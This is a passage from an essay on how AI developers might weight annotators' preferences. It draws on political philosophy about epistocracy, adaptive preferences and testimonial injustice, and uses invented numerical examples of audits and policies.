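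A developer could measure these errors by having a random sample of people deliberate and comparing their conclusions with the predictions, separately for each group. Past Deliberative Polls recorded individual participants' answers before and after deliberation, so they would allow a cheaper first test. But the published results may be in the model's training data, so a new poll would be a fairer test.

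## Does weighting by reflection privilege some populations?

A developer that could tell which people had thought hardest might be tempted to give them more influence. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of such a scheme in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought everyone should have a vote but that educated people should have more than one. When two people disagree about shared business, one has to give way, and Mill thought it worse for the wiser person to yield to the more ignorant one than the other way round. In an election, he argued, nobody has to yield completely, because every opinion can count for something and the better ones for more.

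Mill admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought groups could be roughly compared. He therefore proposed extra votes for university graduates and for certain occupations, such as foremen and bankers. He rejected wealth as a test because it depends too much on luck. He also required that anyone, however poor, be able to earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination, and that people with extra votes never be able to outvote everyone else. If they made up a fifth of the voters, each could have at most three votes. The log-odds weights in the earlier example of two groups violate the second requirement, since they give 40% of the annotators about 70% of the total weight.

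Mill made an exception for decisions that concern only one person. He thought that person could follow their own opinion, even if somebody else was much wiser. So even on his view, a careful annotator has no claim to decide how bluntly a chatbot should talk to another person about their own diet. His argument applies to shared rules, such as what a chatbot may say about a user's relatives.

The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), goes further by proposing to take the vote away from people who cannot show that they are competent. He asks us to imagine a jury that ignores the evidence, or one that convicts a man for being a Muslim. The defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, and a government that knowingly enforced it would wrong him. Brennan concludes that it is unjust to use force to take away people's liberty or property, or to significantly alter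 their prospects, on the basis of incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. Elections have such effects, so he thinks citizens have a right to a competent electorate.

Nobody is forced to use a particular chatbot, so the argument is weaker for AI. It still applies somewhat when people can't avoid a model, such as when an employer uses one to sort job applications. But the jury is an odd analogy for giving some people more weight. Courts choose potential jurors at random and dismiss a few for bias, then show the rest the same evidence and give them one vote each. Under Brennan's principle, a careless verdict is also wrong even if the jury is usually careful. Both points favour improving the conditions in which annotators judge over ranking the annotators.

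### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) gave rule by the competent its modern name, "epistocracy." Estlund grants that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this alone entitles them to more power. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) he replies to the would-be expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, Catholics might be right about what the law should be, but other people can reasonably doubt it, so being right would not give Catholics authority over them. Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including those who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise.

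Education seems like a kind of expertise everyone could accept because, as Estlund grants, a well-educated population would govern itself better. But it doesn't follow that the people who are already educated would govern better than everyone together. They may share other traits, such as class prejudice, that cancel out the benefit. A government could choose a subset of them that matched the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that some biases, such as concealed racism, are impractical to measure, and that there may be others nobody has thought of. Given the history of schemes that favoured some citizens over others, he thinks it reasonable to suspect such biases.

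Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), give a statistical argument for this suspicion. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because they were at higher risk to begin with. Similarly, knowledge could improve people's political judgment even if those who have it judge worse than those who don't. Few people have much practical reason to learn about politics, so many of those who do may be partisans looking for arguments to support their side.

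Suppose 100 annotators judge whether a chatbot's summaries of political disputes are fair. In this invented example, knowing the facts improves everyone's judgment by ten percentage points, but the partisans start out worse:

| | People | Judge correctly without the facts | Judge correctly with the facts | Already know the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisans | 40 | 50% | 60% | 36 |
| Others | 60 | 65% | 75% | 4 |

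The 40 people who would pass a test of the facts judge correctly 61.5% of the time, and the 60 who would fail it 64%. Counting only those who pass gives slightly worse results than counting everybody, while teaching everybody the facts raises the average to 69%.

Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no good reason to expect informed people to judge better unless we can rule out cases like this one. They don't claim that informed people usually judge worse. We can rule out such cases for some questions. Engineers may differ from other people in class and income, but those differences probably don't affect which of two bridge designs they think is safer. Giving any profession more weight on how a chatbot should discuss abortion would be much harder to defend.

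None of this proves that counting people equally gives better decisions, as Estlund accepts, and as do Ingham and Wiens. The case for equal weight on questions of value has to rest on fairness. Everyone who will live with the rules has a claim to a say in them, whether or not they are a good judge.

Two proposals would estimate what an informed public would choose, without excluding anyone by a test. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan favours a system in which everyone votes and the government calculates how the public would have voted if fully informed. He points out that ordinary elections already give richer people more influence because they vote at higher rates, and thinks his system would reduce this advantage. In *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (2022), Ahlstrom-Vij illustrates the calculation with a survey of 2,194 people after Britain's referendum on leaving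 the European Union. Simulating full knowledge raised support for remaining from 49.4% to 54.5%.

Ahlstrom-Vij says the method is not rule by the competent, since everybody's vote goes into the model. But he reports that such models change the answers of poor people, rural people and those who left school early more than other people's. He takes this as a sign that the method works, because these groups tend to know less about politics. It also means the people with the least power would have their answers changed the most. Ingham and Wiens add that the model can adjust only for traits somebody has measured.

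López-Guerra (2021) defends the other proposal, a lottery in which only a random sample of citizens vote, after exercises that prepare them for the decision. Brennan's version adds a test at the end, and Ingham and Wiens object that this brings back the original problem, since people from some backgrounds will find the test easier. Without the test, and with attendance compulsory or well paid, Ingham and Wiens think the voters would differ from the public only in being better informed. A developer could copy this design by paying a random sample of people to learn about a question and then counting everyone who took part, however well they did.

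### How a rule about reflection becomes a rule about people

AI developers don't currently give everyone equal weight either. A small group of PhD students labelled the preferences for *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models that handle images and sound as well as text. The researchers dropped 15% of the samples because the students could not agree, and argued that clear criteria limited the effect of the annotators' similarity. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews datasets in which people judged how good arguments were. The datasets' creators mostly chose annotators who agreed with experts, had expertise themselves or knew the language well. They tried to balance the annotators' backgrounds in only five datasets, and in three they excluded people whose labels didn't match other people's.

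Excluding people for disagreeing with others can remove sincere participants. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways of detecting careless annotators on two datasets in which earlier checks had already identified them. In one dataset, 123 people, 19 of them known to be careless, had rated the same 350 items for harmful language. Beyond the worst-scoring few per cent, the methods increasingly removed sincere people with unusual opinions. Once they had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average ratings moved away from those of the sincere annotators. Most careless annotators looked much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over, so a developer who rewarded steadiness would have given them extra weight.

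A rule that favours reflection need not mention class or nationality to select for them. It can do so in at least five ways:

- **Free time.** A weekend of discussion costs more to a parent without childcare, or to someone who works shifts, than to a salaried office worker.
- **Schooling.** People who have spent years in classrooms are used to reading a briefing and being questioned about it.
- **Language.** OpenAI's survey was open only to people who could read English.
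- **Argument as a form.** For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators had to justify some of their choices in writing. Auditors graded the reasons as high, medium or low quality, and annotators who repeatedly gave poor ones lost their place. This catches people who paste in text or let a chatbot write for them, but it could also penalise someone who judges well and writes badly.
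- **Trust.** People who distrust a company are less likely to accept its invitation, especially if an AI will interview them.

These differences multiply. If 90% of one group and 75% of another get past each of five such hurdles, 59% of the first group will remain but only 24% of the second. If the groups started equal in size, they would then make up 71% and 29% of the participants, although no single hurdle looked very unfair.

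### Judgments people don't make alone

Most of the methods in earlier sections treat a considered judgment as something each person reaches individually and reports privately, but in some traditions people reach it together. The philosopher Kwasi Wiredu described how Ashanti elders in what is now Ghana talked a question through until they agreed on what to do, even if their beliefs still differed. A private questionnaire afterwards would have recorded their remaining disagreements but not the decision they had worked to reach.

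Other people defer to someone they trust. A woman asked how a chatbot should answer questions about fasting during pregnancy might reply that she would ask her imam. She may have thought carefully about whom to trust, as a patient does in choosing a doctor, and her considered answer is the one she gives after asking him. But an auditor grading written reasons could easily mark her reply as low quality.

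Deference can also hide disagreement. If only senior men speak for a community, its collective judgment may leave out what women and younger people think. A reasonable compromise is to give participants a few days to consult whomever they normally would, then take their answers in private. This still favours the individual, because it lets people depart from the group without telling anyone. That seems worth accepting, since people can still follow the group's view if they want to, and dissenters may have no safe way to disagree in a public meeting.

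### When people have learned to want less

A steady preference can result from deprivation. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People form adaptive preferences like the fox's when they stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible, which he thought was compatible with autonomy.

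The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but under 3% of the widows did, although widows were generally worse off. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not seem angry about it until a government programme encouraged them to see that their situation could change.

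These women might well have given the same answers every month, and some might have endorsed them on reflection. So stable answers don't rule out the problem here, and may even be a warning sign. Something similar could happen with chatbots. If a company's model has always been poor in Hausa and Hausa speakers have learned to expect little from it, they may rate a mediocre answer 90 out of 100 every time, and the company may conclude that the model's Hausa needs no improvement. Advantage can also shape preferences, as when someone used to obedient staff rates a grovelling chatbot as merely polite.

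Nussbaum's solution was a list of things, such as health and bodily safety, that a government should secure for everyone, whatever their preferences. A developer could similarly require a chatbot to tell a user in danger where to find help, even if users in her position rate such answers poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a related worry that combined preferences may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable.

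But if outsiders may discount a preference because deprivation produced it, they can discount nearly anything poor people say. Serene Khader warns against this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She argues that deprived people often make the best of bad options and know it. A woman who puts up with an unfair marriage may want fairness but need the income and standing the marriage gives her. Even people whose preferences are adaptive in one area can judge well in others. Khader wants development workers to discuss a suspect preference with the person who has it, and find out what purpose it serves, before trying to change it.

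Her warning counts strongly against using adaptive preferences to set weights between people, because those who are already deprived would then lose influence too. The concept is better used as a reason to ask people more questions. The company could show its Hausa speakers what the chatbot does in English and ask them to rate the answers again. If their scores fall to 40, they will have corrected their own ratings, and if the scores stay at 90, the company has some reason to believe them.

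### When the first report is the evidence

If a chatbot's joke about a woman's religion hurts her, her report is evidence of that hurt, and a balanced discussion afterward cannot make the report false. The discussion may change her mind about something else, such as whether chatbots should refuse to make such jokes. Developers should keep both her first report and her considered judgment, because replacing the first with the second would lose the information that the joke hurt her.

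Demanding reasons can suppress such reports. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), retells the story of Carmita Wood, who left a university job in the 1970s because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted name for what had happened and said her reasons were personal, so her claim failed. Wood later met other women with similar experiences, and they began to call it sexual harassment. Reflection helped a great deal, but the women reflected together, starting from a reaction that none of them could yet have justified to an official.

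Averages can also hide reports of this kind. Suppose that 10 of 100 annotators belong to the group a joke is about and rate its harm at 90 out of 100, while the others rate it at 10. The average is 18, so a developer who counts only scores over 50 as harmful would miss the problem. Separate ratings for each group would show it.

Estlund also rejects the kind of argument that would give the targeted group extra votes because its members understand the harm better. He thinks people can reasonably doubt that victims of injustice know best what justice requires, since being a victim may also distort someone's judgment. But his objection applies to extra authority, and a developer can treat people's reports as evidence without giving them authority. A doctor takes a patient's word that something hurts without letting the patient choose the diagnosis. Some people may exaggerate, so a report of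 hurt should lead the developer to investigate but need not settle the rule.

### People who decline to deliberate

In Meta's forum on chatbots, 39% of the people invited took part. Suppose 60% of the participants in a forum with that turnout end up supporting a proposal. Support among everyone invited would be 23% if all those who declined would have opposed the proposal after the same discussion, and 84% if they would all have supported it. The true figure is probably somewhere near the middle, but we can't tell where from the discussion itself.

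A developer can narrow the range by recording everyone's first answers before inviting them. If 40% of those who declined supported the proposal at first, counting their first answers alongside the participants' considered ones gives 48%, which turns a clear majority into a narrow minority. This method mixes two kinds of judgment and assumes that those who declined would not have changed their minds. Leaving them out assumes that they would have reached the same views as the participants, which seems less likely when so many had different reasons for staying away.

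Those reasons matter, and organisers could learn many of them by asking a single exit question. Someone who had no childcare can come if the developer pays for it. Someone who doesn't care about the topic may have chosen to leave it to others. A third person may refuse because she thinks the company shouldn't be making the decision, which is a considered judgment about a question the organisers didn't ask. None of them has given up the right to have their preferences counted, so their first answers should keep full weight.

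### Four policies and how to check them

The arguments so far bear on four policies a developer might adopt:

| Policy | What it assumes | Who gains | How harm would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on first reactions | Every group's quick answers are about equally close to its considered ones | People who are already informed about the topic and answer consistently | A group's view changes sharply when a sample of its members reconsiders |
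| Equal weight on considered judgments, with paid time and support | The support reaches everyone and doesn't steer them | Groups whose first answers were furthest from their considered ones | Some groups stay away, or different briefings lead to different conclusions |
| Weight by measured stability | Steady answers are thoughtful | People with simple rules, fixed habits or a party line to follow | A group's share of the weight falls below its share of the people |
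| Weight by competence | The test measures what matters, and no hidden bias comes with it | People with more schooling, and whoever writes the test | Results move towards what high-scoring groups wanted all along |

For questions of value, weighting by stability is the hardest option to defend. It rewards careless people who always give the same answer, and it can penalise those who weigh more facts. Weighting by competence is defensible when a question has a checkable answer. Counting first reactions equally costs little and is fair in an obvious sense, but it leaves each group's initial errors uncorrected. Paying for people to reflect and then counting everyone equally avoids most of these problems, provided that people from every group take part.

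Whichever policy it chooses, a developer can check the effect on each group, most simply by calculating the group's share of the total weight. Suppose 300 of 1,000 annotators live in rural areas, and a stability rule gives them an average weight of 0.6 and everyone else 1.1 on average. The rural share then falls from 30% to 19% (180/950).

A second check is how often the finished model does what most of the group wanted, before and after the weighting. The comparison should include the considered judgments of a random sample from each group, because a policy that overrides people's first answers may still serve them well. These invented figures for the rural annotators show the difference:

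| How often the model matches the group's | Before weighting | After weighting, case 1 | After weighting, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 62% | 51% | 51% |
| Considered answers | 58% | 49% | 67% |

An audit that used only first answers would find the same harm in both cases, even though in the second the weighting has brought the model closer to what rural people think after reflection.

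Such audits need a reliable estimate of what each group thinks, which standard methods for cleaning up annotations are bad at providing. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The more items the two groups disagreed about, the worse the standard methods were at recovering the minority's view, because they treated its disagreement as error. The paper's own method estimates a separate answer for each group as well as each annotator's reliability, and it recovered most of the minority's answers. It was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had less data on the minority. It also assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer if they made an effort, which is seldom true of real groups.

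An audit can find harm only to groups that someone thought to record, which is a version of Estlund's worry about hidden traits. Developers can partly avoid this problem by also grouping people by how they answer, as Polis did in Anthropic's experiment. A cluster of annotators who keep losing after the weighting deserves a closer look, even if they differ in age, income and nationality.
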